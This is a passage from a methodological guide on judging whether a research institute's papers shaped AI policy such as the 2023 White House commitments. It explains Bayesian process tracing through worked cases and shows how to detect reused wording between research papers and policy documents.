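| Officials needed an announcement and took what companies would sign | Politics | Stronger options dropped during negotiation |

The last explanation could be true together with any of the other four. It would explain why officials stopped where they did, and one of the others would explain where the clause came from.

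### What American AI documents contained before 2021

Reading what American officials were already writing is one way to examine the second rival explanation in the table. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in total, that the federal government had posted on AI.gov as key to its AI strategy. Schiff used the multiple streams framework to code individual paragraphs for the events, problems, solutions and participants they mentioned.

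Schiff compared two sets of predictions. If the traditional approach to technology policy prevailed, the documents would emphasize economic growth, international competition and expert advice. If a newer "transformative" approach had taken hold, they would emphasize social and ethical aims and give the public a larger role.

The results mostly favoured the traditional approach. Nearly 96% of the focusing events mentioned, and 84% of the statistics and other indicators, were of the traditional kind. Warnings by public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. Ethics came up in 57 documents and innovation in 59, but ethics was the dominant theme in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. Cooperation, research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training were the four most common solutions and made up 53% of the total. Only 24 documents called for public engagement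 as a concrete solution.

Schiff suggests two explanations from Kingdon's policy stream. Sweeping social reforms may have been unacceptable to American policymakers, and some ethical aims had no agreed technical method. Privacy did better because it seemed open to a technical fix. In a 2019 document, NIST reported broad agreement that ethical considerations should inform AI standards, but said it was unclear how.

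This gives research institutes a plausible way to influence policy. An official may already want safer AI but lack a procedure that a company could follow, and a paper that supplies one makes the idea more feasible. An assessor could check whether the provision contains procedural details that appear in the paper but not in earlier government documents.

The documents also strengthen the second rival explanation. Many recommended risk assessment, standards, monitoring and reporting, and 54 of the 63 mentioned security or military problems. Officials who wanted tests for dangerous uses of AI in 2023 could have built on this material without reading anything from GovAI. But the documents end before the Biden administration took office and almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. If warnings from AI experts carried more weight in 2023, possible reasons include the new administration, the new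 technology and any research that officials read in the meantime.

Schiff did all the coding alone, and nearly all the documents came from the executive branch. They leave out private meetings and lobbying unless an agency happened to mention them. The study therefore gives good evidence of which ideas were circulating but little evidence of who introduced them.

### Can the framework be wrong?

Critics of the multiple streams framework most often complain that it can accommodate any outcome. An analyst can say that a window opened and the streams met if a policy changes, or that the streams failed to meet if it doesn't. Unless the analyst can recognize a window without knowing the result, the explanation only redescribes what happened. Cairney and Jones say that researchers can define and measure individual parts of the framework, but that the whole is hard to test because it is metaphorical.

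Cairney and Jones report a review by Michael Jones and colleagues that found 1,933 publications since 2000 citing Kingdon's work. Only 311 of them applied the multiple streams framework. About a third of those discussed all five main concepts (the three streams, windows and entrepreneurs), and 39 stated clear hypotheses. Cairney and Jones then examined 41 articles, drawn mainly from a list that a leading scholar of the framework had chosen to show the field at its best. Only three tested hypotheses, and they tested different things by different methods, so together their results establish little.

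*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, a later book on the framework, makes the related criticism that Kingdon's metaphors allow researchers to give the same concept incompatible meanings. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) calls the foundations of the framework's success "shaky". These criticisms come from people who work with the framework and want to improve it.

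Some parts of the multiple streams framework can be tested. Robinson and Eller surveyed participants in violence prevention in Texas schools and found that the same people worked on both problems and solutions, contrary to the idea of separate streams. The AI case looks similar. The head of OpenAI signed the statement on extinction, its staff helped write policy proposals, and the company made the White House commitments, so OpenAI was active in all three streams. An assessor who expected separate groups in each stream would overlook the most important rival to GovAI's claims.

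Scholars also disagree about softening. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who developed a related theory of policy change, found that radical change can come quickly when a decision moves to a body with little attachment to existing policy. In 2023 there were few binding rules on AI companies to displace, and the White House commitments came together within months. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that some institute must have spent years softening opinion beforehand.

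Later scholars have tried to make the framework more exact. Nicole Herweg, Reimut Zohlnhöfer and Nikolaos Zahariadis suggested that a proposal is much less likely to reach the agenda if it fails the policy community's tests of feasibility and acceptability. Pautz notes that they also adapted the framework to parliamentary systems by treating party leaders, party experts and interest groups as the central entrepreneurs. That version suits Downing Street better than Kingdon's original. Schiff's paired predictions are another attempt, and a useful model, because the documents could have contradicted either set.

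An assessor can use the multiple streams framework to explain why the companies made pledges in 2023 and not in 2021, and to notice causes outside the research literature, but not to show that one organization mattered. The framework requires a usable proposal to be available when the policy window opens, and in 2023 several organizations had one. Even a well-confirmed hypothesis about which proposals succeed would not identify which organization's proposal the drafter had read.

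### The companies as the source of the idea

The strongest rival to GovAI's claim is that the companies thought of the provision themselves or were already acting on it. OpenAI had outsiders attack GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. A company that already does this has little to lose by promising it, and may gain if competitors have to do the same. Officials in a hurry also have good reason to choose practices that at least one signatory has shown to be workable.

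Company staff also helped write some of the research. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind was lead author of "Model evaluation for extreme risks", which proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities. Its co-authors included Markus Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Anderljung led "Frontier AI Regulation", which called for safety standards and government oversight of the most capable models. Its co-authors included Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic were among the seven companies that made the White House commitments.

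This raises the possibility of reverse causation, in which the companies influenced the research. Suppose OpenAI had decided in 2022 to use outside testers. Its staff could have put the practice into a joint paper in May 2023, and its negotiators could have offered the same practice to the White House in June. The paper would precede the provision and closely resemble it without having caused it.

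Co-authorship is also compatible with influence by GovAI. Companies are large, and one employee's name on a paper does not show that senior management agreed. "Frontier AI Regulation" itself notes that authorship does not imply endorsement by an author's employer. A joint paper might have given a company's policy staff an argument to use with reluctant colleagues, or shown officials that people from competing firms could agree. GovAI might then have changed a company's position by working with its employees.

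To choose between these accounts, an assessor needs to know more than who the authors were:

1. Did any company use the practice, or plan to, before the first draft of the paper? If so, the paper did not give that company the idea.
2. Who wrote the relevant passage? A lead author from GovAI may have taken it from a company colleague, and the reverse can happen too.
3. Did the provision ask more of the companies than they were already doing? An addition that they resisted is unlikely to have come from them.
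4. Who first raised it in the negotiations, and what had that person read?

Outside testing may also have been routine at one signatory and new to another. The first company's practice might then explain the clause, and a paper might have helped persuade the second company to accept it.

Job moves also make it harder to trace an idea's origin. Leung helped found GovAI before joining OpenAI. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had moved to Google DeepMind by the time he co-wrote "Model evaluation for extreme risks". If either of them brought an idea from GovAI into a company, an assessor who started the timeline in 2023 would credit the company with it. But people also change their minds and learn from colleagues in a new job, so their earlier employment does not show where the idea came from. The assessor would need something Leung or Dafoe wrote before moving, or the recollection of a colleague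 who was there when the company adopted the practice.

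## Weighing evidence with process tracing and Bayes' rule

An official who drafted the White House commitments might remember reading GovAI's survey in June 2023. That would support the claim that the survey changed the draft, but the official could have read it and still taken the clause from a company. An assessor therefore has to compare how likely the recollection would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the clause came from somewhere else. Process tracing organizes the search for evidence around this comparison. Bayes' rule uses the two likelihoods to calculate how much each finding should change the assessor's confidence.

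### Predicting the traces

Process tracing needs a claim with identifiable steps. The claim that GovAI's e-mailed survey led the official to add outsiders to the draft has four steps. Before searching for evidence, the assessor writes down what traces each step would have left if it had happened.

| Step | Trace to look for | If the trace is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The authors e-mail the survey | The message, in either mailbox, dated before the clause | Almost fatal, if both mailboxes are complete |
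| The official reads it | A note, or a forwarded copy with a comment | Counts for little, since most reading leaves no record |
| The official adds outsiders because of it | An earlier draft that covers only staff | Fatal, if the earlier draft already covers outsiders |
| | A comment on the change that mentions the survey | Counts for little |
| The companies accept the change | Company replies to the new draft | Counts for little, since they may have agreed by phone |

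A useful prediction specifies a document, the files it should be in and its possible dates. The assessor should also make predictions for the rival explanations. For example, if a company supplied the clause, there should be a message from the company proposing it, and the draft should have changed after the message arrived.

In *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, Befani (2021) warns that evaluators may search mainly for evidence that supports their preferred claim, read ambiguous evidence in its favour, and forget known evidence against it. A dated list of predictions makes all three errors easier for readers to spot.

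Claims often change during the search for evidence. Befani describes an evaluation of a toolkit that the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) published for analysing cities in crisis. The initial claim was that the toolkit had influenced the city government's resilience strategy in Amman, Jordan. The evaluators then noticed that the toolkit had come out a month after the strategy, but learned that a draft had been in use earlier. Their revised claim was that the draft shaped the interview protocols for a study, the study led to a brief of recommendations, and the city put those recommendations into its strategy. Revising a claim in this way is reasonable, but the assessor should then write new predictions and look for evidence other than whatever prompted the revision.

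### The four tests

The value of a piece of evidence depends on two probabilities. Its sensitivity is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, and its false-positive rate (Befani's "Type I error") is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Process tracers sort evidence into four types of test, using names that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera made popular.

A straw in the wind is evidence that is about as likely whether or not the claim is true, so it barely changes our confidence in the claim. The official's attendance at a conference where GovAI staff spoke would be one example. A hoop test has high sensitivity, but its false-positive rate isn't low. For the GovAI survey to have influenced the clause, the official must have had access to it before the clause appeared. Failing this test counts strongly against the claim, but passing it doesn't establish influence,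 because many officials who had access will have ignored the survey. A smoking-gun test has a very low false-positive rate and only low or middling sensitivity. A margin note reading "see GovAI survey" beside the new clause would be hard to explain if the survey had no influence, but few drafters leave such notes. A doubly decisive test has both high sensitivity and a low false-positive rate. A complete drafting log that recorded the source of every change would provide one, if it existed.

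The numbers below are illustrative. The last two columns show how confident an assessor should be after the search, having started at 0.5.

| Test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

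The test names are labels for regions of a continuous scale. Befani found that workshop participants tended to confuse hoop tests with smoking guns, which helped persuade her that evaluators needed the numbers.

The kind of test a search provides also depends on how complete the records are. Suppose a search would find the e-mail to the official 95% of the time if the authors had sent it, and 1% of the time if they hadn't (somebody might mistake another message for it). Failing to find it would lower confidence that they sent it from 0.5 to 0.05. If the official had deleted most messages from that month, so that a search would find the e-mail only 40% of the time even if it had been sent, the same failure would lower confidence only to 0.38. Assessors should therefore record where they searched and which records were missing.

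### Bayes' rule

Let T stand for the claim and O for an observation. P(T) is the prior, the assessor's confidence before seeing O, and P(T | O) is the posterior, the confidence after seeing it. The long form of Bayes' rule is:

P(T | O) = P(T) × P(O | T) ÷ [P(T) × P(O | T) + P(not T) × P(O | not T)]

P(O | T) is the sensitivity, and P(O | not T) is the false-positive rate. The numerator is the probability that the claim is true and the evidence appears. The denominator adds to this the probability that the claim is false but the evidence appears.

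Befani applies the rule to the middle of the Amman claim, that researchers had used the interview protocols in the study behind the brief. The evaluators had access to the shared file system and saw that the protocols had last been opened around the time the fieldwork began. They judged that this would be fairly likely if the researchers had used the protocols (0.75), and unlikely if they hadn't (0.2). From a prior of 0.5:

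0.5 × 0.75 ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.375 ÷ 0.475 = 0.79

In 1,000 similar cases, the claim would be true in 500, and 375 of those would have a file record like this one. It would be false in the other 500, and 100 of those would have such a record. The claim would therefore be true in 375 of the 475 cases with the record, or 79%.

The odds form of the rule is quicker to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

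The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.75 ÷ 0.2 = 3.75. A prior of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 3.75 to 1, which is a probability of 3.75 ÷ 4.75 = 0.79. When the evidence fails to appear, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate). If the researchers had last opened the files at some other time, the ratio would have been 0.25 ÷ 0.8 = 0.31, and confidence would have fallen to 0.24.

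Befani sets the prior at 0.5 when she wants the evidence to "speak for itself", but that choice still affects the posterior. With a prior of 0.2, the same file record would give a posterior of only 0.48. An assessor should therefore base the prior on the track record of similar claims where one exists.

People tend to react too weakly to evidence when they judge it by feel. In an experiment that Befani describes, participants chose one of two bags without knowing which it was. One bag held 700 red balls and 300 blue, and the other held 300 red and 700 blue. Participants then drew 12 balls, putting each one back. Those who drew eight red and four blue estimated, on average, a 0.7 chance that they had the mostly red bag. The correct answer is 0.97, because each red ball multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue one divides them by the same amount, which leaves odds of about 30 to 1.

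However, the participants knew what was in the bags, whereas nobody knows how often officials open, forward or cite a report that has no effect on them. In policy work, most of the error is therefore likely to come from the estimates.

### Estimating the false-positive rate

If a claim is false, any of several rival explanations could be true, so the false-positive rate is an average over the rivals, weighted by how plausible each one is. Suppose an assessor finds the survey in the drafter's working folder. If the survey didn't prompt the clause, there is a 75% chance that company practice did and a 25% chance that another institute's report did. A drafter who relied on company practice would have had the survey on file 10% of the time, and one who was collecting institutes' reports would have had it 50% of the time. The false-positive rate is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2. An assessor who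 forgot about the other institute would put the rate at 0.1, which would double the likelihood ratio.

An assessor can also understate the rate by choosing the test after seeing the results. In the Amman case, the evaluators first looked for wording that the brief shared with the interview protocols, found none, and had to look elsewhere for strong evidence. If a claim is false and each of five places has a 0.2 chance of yielding a misleading trace, someone who looks in all five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one. Counting the failed searches as well corrects this. If shared wording had a 0.5 chance of appearing when the claim was true and a 0.01 chance when it was false, its absence would reduce the 0.79 to about 0.65.

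As a rough check for bias, Befani suggests being suspicious of low estimates of sensitivity or the false-positive rate when whoever commissioned the evaluation wants the claim confirmed. Underestimating the false-positive rate makes favourable evidence look stronger than it is, and underestimating sensitivity makes the absence of expected evidence count less against the claim than it should.

Assessors who can't settle on single numbers can use ranges. Befani's scale treats 0.70–0.85 as cautious confidence, 0.85–0.95 as high confidence, 0.95–0.99 as reasonable certainty, and higher values as practical certainty. If the sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and the false-positive rate is between 0.01 and 0.05, the likelihood ratio is between 17 and 95, and a prior of 0.5 rises to between 0.94 and 0.99. Nearly all of that spread comes from the false-positive rate, so assessors should focus on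 estimating that rate. The numbers may come from one evaluator or a group of experts. Formal methods for consulting experts differ mainly in how much the experts can talk to one another before settling on a figure.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the claim about the survey starts with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 0.25 to 1. An official tells the assessor that the survey prompted the clause, and this statement has a likelihood ratio of 4. A newspaper has reported the same thing, and its report would have a ratio of 3 if it were independent. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives odds of 0.25 × 4 × 3 = 3, and confidence rises to 0.75.

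This calculation is wrong if the reporter's only source was the same official. The article would then have appeared whether the official was right or mistaken, so the article's likelihood ratio is 1 once the assessor has heard from the official. The correct posterior odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 0.5.

For two items of evidence, the rule is:

P(O₁ and O₂ | T) = P(O₁ | T) × P(O₂ | O₁ and T)

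The same rule applies with "not T" in place of T. The assessor estimates the probability of the second item assuming the first has already appeared, and can multiply the original figures only if the first item doesn't change the probability of the second. In a study of deforestation in Brazil, Befani considers whether slaughterhouses would sign an agreement not to buy cattle from deforesters and then spend money on complying. If the agreement had worked, she would expect 95% to sign and 80% of signatories to invest. In the other order, she would expect 77% to invest and 99% of those to have signed. Either way, 76% would do both, so the order doesn't matter as long as each later estimate takes account of the earlier evidence.

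Pieces of evidence can be independent of each other if a claim is true but dependent if it is false. Befani gives the example of employees who want an evaluator to believe in their organization's success. They can each describe a real success without consulting one another, but they have more reason to agree on a story beforehand if the success wasn't real. Five matching interviews with a think tank's staff could therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

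When pieces of evidence are partly dependent, Befani suggests halving the gap between the later item's sensitivity and false-positive rate before multiplying the likelihood ratios. An item with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 would become 0.5 and 0.3, and its likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to 1.7. Probability theory doesn't justify halving in particular, so the adjustment is best used to test whether the conclusion still holds when the later item counts for less.

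### Confidence in a chain of steps

The other common error is to treat confidence in each step as confidence in the whole claim. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure of each of the four steps in the claim about the survey. If the steps are independent, the probability that all four happened is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. The claim is therefore more likely to be false than true, even though each step is likely to be true. To be 80% sure of the whole claim, the assessor would need to be about 95% sure of each step.

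If the steps aren't independent, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 0.2, if no two steps ever fail together, to 0.8, if they always do. It can never exceed the probability of the weakest step. An analyst can avoid guessing by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones took place. The official can't have acted on the survey without receiving it, so the analyst estimates how likely the official was to act on it once it had arrived. Multiplying these estimates gives the right answer whether or not the steps are independent.

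The wording of the overall claim matters too. The Brazilian study credited three policies with reducing deforestation, at confidence levels of 0.97, 0.92 and 0.97. Treating these as independent, Befani calculates a 0.86 probability that all three worked and a 0.9999 probability that at least one did. A think tank that lists several routes to influence can likewise be nearly certain that at least one mattered without knowing which.

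### The gorilla permits

Like the GovAI case, the policy change in Uganda that IIED evaluated involved a research group, a body that made the decision, and a person who belonged to both.

Tourists pay for a permit to see the mountain gorillas in Bwindi Impenetrable National Park, and part of the fee goes to nearby residents. According to IIED's *Influencing policy change in Uganda*, the board of the Uganda Wildlife Authority approved an increase in this amount from $5 to $10 per permit in October 2014. The Uganda Poverty and Conservation Learning Group, part of a network that IIED led, had campaigned for the change and regarded it as an example of good practice. An internal IIED team carried out the evaluation, with Befani advising on methods, so the evaluators were judging a success that their own organization might want to claim.

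They began with the broad idea that the group had influenced conservation decisions in Uganda, and narrowed it as they learned more. The group had worked with two partners to investigate why people kept taking resources from the park illegally after years of projects meant to combine conservation with development. It found that local people thought the benefits of conservation were shared unfairly. The group's chairman then wrote to the authority asking it to raise the share from $5 to $10, and a member of the group who also belonged to the authority championed the change there.

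The authority also had other reasons to act. In IIED's interview *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017), Befani recalls that the price of a permit had just gone up, increasing pressure from communities for a larger share. The authority became worried when the research linked illegal activity to discontent over revenue. She concludes that the authority did not act simply because the group suggested it.

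Befani later set out the case as a grid of five claims against six kinds of evidence. The same evidence plays a different part in each row. The group's research report is doubly decisive for the claim that the group did the research, but irrelevant to whether the research changed the decision. For that claim, that the group influenced the content of the decision and perhaps its timing, she used these figures:

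| Evidence | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mails or minutes that acknowledge the research | 0.77 | 0.28 | 2.75 |
| The letter asking for $10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| No sign of another report with similar conclusions | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Board minutes in which the group's member proposes the change | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |
| All four, if independent | 0.139 | 0.00084 | 165 |

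A likelihood ratio of 165 raises a prior of 0.5 to a posterior of 0.994. Befani also calculated a posterior of 0.9998 for the claim that the group did the research, and about 0.01 for the rival claim that the authority had relied on someone else's research.

Another claim was that the group had used its findings to ask for the increase. The letter and the board minutes were both smoking guns for this claim. The letter alone would raise confidence to 0.980, and the two together would raise it to 0.9997 if they were independent. But someone who had sent the letter might well repeat the request at the board, so Befani discounted the minutes and got 0.993. For the claim about influence, she treated the same two items as independent. Applying the same discount there would lower confidence from 0.994 to 0.97.

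The false-positive rates are more doubtful. The letter shows that the group asked for $10, but a group campaigning for $10 would have asked whether or not its campaign made any difference. The same is true of its member's proposal to the board. The exact match with the final figure is still some evidence of influence, since an authority acting alone might have chosen $8. But with false-positive rates of 0.4 for the letter and 0.3 for the minutes, which seem at least as reasonable as 0.15 and 0.05, confidence falls to 0.91. Also using a prior of 0.2 would lower it to 0.72.

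The last claim in the grid was that the authority had been considering a similar change before the group began lobbying, but had not worked out the details or realized how urgent it was. A written record of this would raise the probability of that claim from 0.5 to 0.83. The group could still have supplied the figure and the urgency, so the record would not refute its influence, but it would narrow the claim of influence to timing and detail. In its own summary, IIED says the group appeared to have "accelerated and shaped" the decision.

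The evaluators could not talk to some people who might have given them stronger evidence. Befani said in the IIED interview that this kept confidence in some parts of the claim from being very high, and so limited confidence in the whole. Her later figures are hard to reconcile with that. The calculation includes only the evidence the team collected and does not account for the missing interviews. Someone who is 99.4% confident should think there is at most a 1.2% chance that another interview would cut that confidence to 50% or less. If the missing witnesses were at all likely to say that the board had already made up its mind, 99.4% was too high.

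*Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016), an earlier briefing on the method, argues that evaluations should establish whether a clearly defined process of change took place, because measuring the net effect of one intervention cannot capture everything behind a policy change. The Ugandan evidence establishes fairly well that such a process took place, but it is much weaker on whether the board, under pressure from communities and worried about the park, would have doubled the share anyway.

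### The dispute over Bayesian process tracing

Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, have developed a more demanding version of the method that requires the explanations under comparison to be mutually exclusive. Befani instead compares each claim with its own negation and allows several claims to be true together.

Zaks has criticized Bayesian process tracing partly for treating rival explanations as mutually exclusive, which Zaks's work shows they rarely are. Suppose an assessor treats "the survey prompted the clause" and "company practice prompted the clause" as the only two possibilities, assigns each a probability of 0.5, and then finds an e-mail in which a company proposes outside testing. If that e-mail had a 0.8 chance of existing under the company explanation and a 0.05 chance under the survey explanation, the probability of the survey explanation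 would drop to 0.06, even though both the survey and company practice could have played a part.

Fairfield and Charman, in a reply written with the political scientist Andrew Bennett, answered that researchers can always restate their explanations so that they exclude one another. Here the four explanations would be the survey alone, company practice alone, both, or neither. Suppose each has a prior of 0.25, and the e-mail had a 0.8 chance of existing if company practice played a part and a 0.05 chance if it did not. The probabilities of "company practice alone" and "both" then rise to 0.47 each, and the other two fall to 0.03 each. The probability that the survey played some part is 0.03 + 0.47 = 0.5, the same as before. The reply is logically sound, but it means more work, because five possible influences would produce 32 combinations, and few assessors could say how likely an e-mail was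 under each.

Zaks also doubted that the method protects researchers from bias when they move back and forth between evidence and explanations. Its supporters say that the order of the evidence doesn't matter, since the rules of probability give the same posterior whichever item comes first. The arithmetic is correct, but someone who has already read the e-mails may choose different likelihoods from someone who hasn't, and no formula corrects for that. Zaks accepted the method as a useful framework for this kind of research, but concluded that in its current state it introduced more bias than it removed and took a lot of time to learn.

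The defenders disagree about how much evidence is enough. Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. According to Befani, they say evidence "speaks loudly" at 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000. She considers this far too strict, because social scientists accept 95% confidence, which she equates with a ratio of 19, or about 13 decibels. The comparison is loose, since a 95% confidence level describes how often a statistical procedure succeeds over many samples, not the probability that one claim is true. But she is right that almost no claim of policy influence would reach a ratio of 1,000 if the evidence were assessed honestly.

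The best argument for using numbers is that tests with the same name can differ greatly in strength. In one of Befani's examples, a claim passes a smoking-gun test with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, but fails a hoop test with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.5. The results cancel out exactly, leaving confidence at 0.5. If the values are instead 0.3 and 0.1 for the smoking gun and 0.97 and 0.4 for the hoop test, confidence falls to 0.13. An assessor who used only the names would report mixed evidence in both cases.

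Bennett considers explicit Bayesian analysis promising but not yet proven to improve on careful informal work. It can show where two people disagree, but he suggests the strongest reason to learn it may be that it clarifies the logic process tracers already follow informally and helps them use it better. He recommends the full calculation only for the few pieces of evidence that best separate the explanations, since calculating everything soon becomes unmanageable. Fairfield and Charman also advise against quantifying every item. For the claim about the survey, an assessor might do the calculation only for the change between drafts and the official's account of it, and publish the sensitivity and false-positive rate for each. A reader who thinks a company would have proposed the clause anyway can then substitute a higher false-positive rate and see whether the conclusion holds.

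## Comparing the wording of research and policy documents

A drafter who works from a research paper may keep some of its phrases. If those phrases remain in the final policy, they are evidence that the drafter read the paper or something based on it. Software can search thousands of documents for shared wording, but an assessor still has to work out how two documents came to share it.

### Finding reused text

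Text reuse is the appearance of the same or nearly the same wording in two documents. Comparing every document with every other soon becomes impractical, because a collection of 500,000 bills contains about 125 billion pairs. When Smith, Cordell and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting and Modeling Local Text Reuse*, looked for copied passages in 19th-century American newspapers and in bills before Congress, they narrowed the search in stages:

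1. Split each document into overlapping sequences of words, called n-grams. With three-word sequences, "experts should test models" gives "experts should test" and "should test models".
2. Build an index showing which documents contain each n-gram. Leave out n-grams that occur only once, and those so common that they are probably stock phrases.
3. Rank pairs of documents by the number and rarity of the n-grams they share, and keep the most promising pairs.
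4. Align the two texts in each remaining pair to find the passages that match best.

Long n-grams produce fewer accidental matches but miss passages where someone has changed a word or two. Smith and colleagues found that sequences of five to seven words worked well on poorly scanned newspapers, and longer ones on the cleaner text of bills.

An assessor comparing a few hundred papers with the three AI documents can skip the index and align every pair. The index is useful when the source is unknown and the search must cover a large archive.

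### A worked alignment

The usual method for the last stage is the Smith-Waterman algorithm, published in 1981 for comparing genetic sequences. It finds the best-matching stretch of two texts, however different the rest is, and allows for some substituted, added and missing words.

Let M(i, j) be the best score of any alignment that ends at word i of one text and word j of the other. The scores along the top and left edges are 0, and the rest follow from:

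M(i, j) = max[0, M(i−1, j−1) + s, M(i−1, j) + g, M(i, j−1) + g]

Here s is the match score if the two words are the same and the mismatch score if they differ. The gap score, g, applies when a word in one text has no counterpart in the other. The 0 lets a new alignment start at any point.

Suppose a report recommends that "experts should test models before release" and a company pledges that "experts will test new models before release". With a match score of 3, a mismatch score of −2 and a gap score of −3, the table fills in as follows.

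| | experts | will | test | new | models | before | release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| experts | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| should | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| test | 0 | 0 | **4** | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **4** | 1 | 0 |
| before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **7** | 4 |
| release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | **10** |

The highest score, 10, is in the bottom right corner. Tracing back from it to the start gives the alignment in bold. "Experts" adds 3, replacing "should" with "will" subtracts 2, "test" adds 3, the extra word "new" subtracts 3, and the last three words add 9. With a mismatch score of −4 instead of −2, the best alignment would have left out "experts should".

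*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used the scores in this example. The scores came from earlier researchers, who had tested different values on 165 bills that experts had labelled for copying. Many programs also subtract more points for starting a gap than for extending it, because inserting a ten-word phrase is only one change.

### What searches of American bills have found

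Most of the evidence on text reuse in policy comes from American state legislatures, where lawmakers with little time or staff often copy bills from other states or from interest groups. In *The Legislative Influence Detector*, Burgess, Giraudy and colleagues (2016) compared about 500,000 state bills with one another and with some 2,400 model bills, which interest groups write for legislators to adopt. They found 45,405 instances of reuse between state bills and 14,137 between model bills and state bills.

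In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin digitized nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from one business lobbying group, along with all state legislation introduced or enacted between 1995 and 2013. They trained a two-stage classifier to recognize bills that shared specific language or underlying concepts with the proposals. They estimated that legislators had derived 10,370 introduced bills (0.8% of the total) and 1,573 enacted bills (0.7%) from the proposals. Legislatures with part-time members, few staff and short sessions were more likely to introduce and enact these bills. This pattern makes copying a more convincing explanation than coincidence, because such legislatures have the most to gain from a ready-made bill.

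Linder and colleagues tested whether text reuse measures the similarity of policies. They aligned each of about 500,000 bills with the 500 bills that a search engine ranked most similar to it. The median alignment score was 18, equivalent to six matching words in a row. Only about 1.3 million of the 225 million alignments scored above 100, which requires at least 34 matching words.

The researchers then used tables in which the non-partisan National Conference of State Legislatures grouped bills by subject. Pairs that scored above 100 usually came from the same table, so precision (the share of flagged pairs that are correct) was high. But most pairs from the same table scored far lower, so recall (sensitivity, or the share of same-table pairs that were flagged) was close to zero. On a summary measure where 1 is perfect, alignment scored 0.17, a simple comparison of vocabulary 0.15, and random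 guessing 0.06.

In two further tests, total scores between two states were 46% higher when one had a history of following the other's policies, and the highest-scoring pairs of bills tended to have sponsors with similar politics. All three tests concern similarity, but two states could have nearly identical bills because both copied a third.

Comparing wording was also easier in these studies than it is when assessing a research institute, because a model bill is already in legal language and a legislator can introduce it almost unchanged. With a research paper, a drafter first has to turn the argument into a policy commitment.

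A match can still be a useful lead. Smith and colleagues noticed that a Vermont newspaper and an Ohio newspaper seemed closely connected by the texts they reprinted, and later found that the editors were brothers-in-law. An assessor who finds an unexpected match between a paper and a policy can likewise look for a personal connection between the people who wrote them.

### Boilerplate, common sources and reverse copying

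Bills contain a lot of boilerplate, such as definitions, effective dates and the standard statement that a legislature has enacted the text. Smith and colleagues labelled 3,400 aligned passages involving the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform. Most were boilerplate, preambles or junk, and only about 16% shared a policy idea. One that did was a section of an earlier bill, the Breastfeeding Promotion Act, that required employers to give nursing mothers breaks and a private place other than a bathroom. It reappeared in the health reform with small changes.

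Almost as many passages matched closely but contained different policies, such as similar training programmes for different medical professions. After filtering out boilerplate, the best classifier found 65% of the passages with a shared idea and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the others. Even that low false-positive rate produces many errors in a large search. Comparing 200 papers with eight provisions takes 1,600 comparisons, which would produce about 43 false matches if none of the papers were connected to the provisions.

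Linder and colleagues reduced the weight of boilerplate without having to label it by hand:

adjusted score = original score × (1 − average similarity to 1,000 randomly chosen alignments)

If two alignments each score 60, but the vocabulary of one has an average similarity of 0.7 to the random sample and that of the other 0.1, their adjusted scores are 18 and 54. An assessor of AI policy can apply the same principle informally. For example, the phrase "trustworthy AI" should count for very little, because governments and companies had used it for years before 2023.

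A common source is harder to deal with because the two documents really do share wording. For example, a GovAI paper and a White House provision might both borrow a phrase from NIST's risk framework. The assessor should add the suspected source to the comparison and look for wording that the paper and the provision share but the source lacks. Smith and colleagues give an example from a story that newspapers reprinted in the 1840s. The 1841 version has "backwards", but two reprints from 1847 have "backward", which suggests that the reprints are more closely related to each other than to the earlier version. Two editors could easily have made that change independently, so an assessor would want several shared changes, or one that nobody had a reason to make, such as a mistake.

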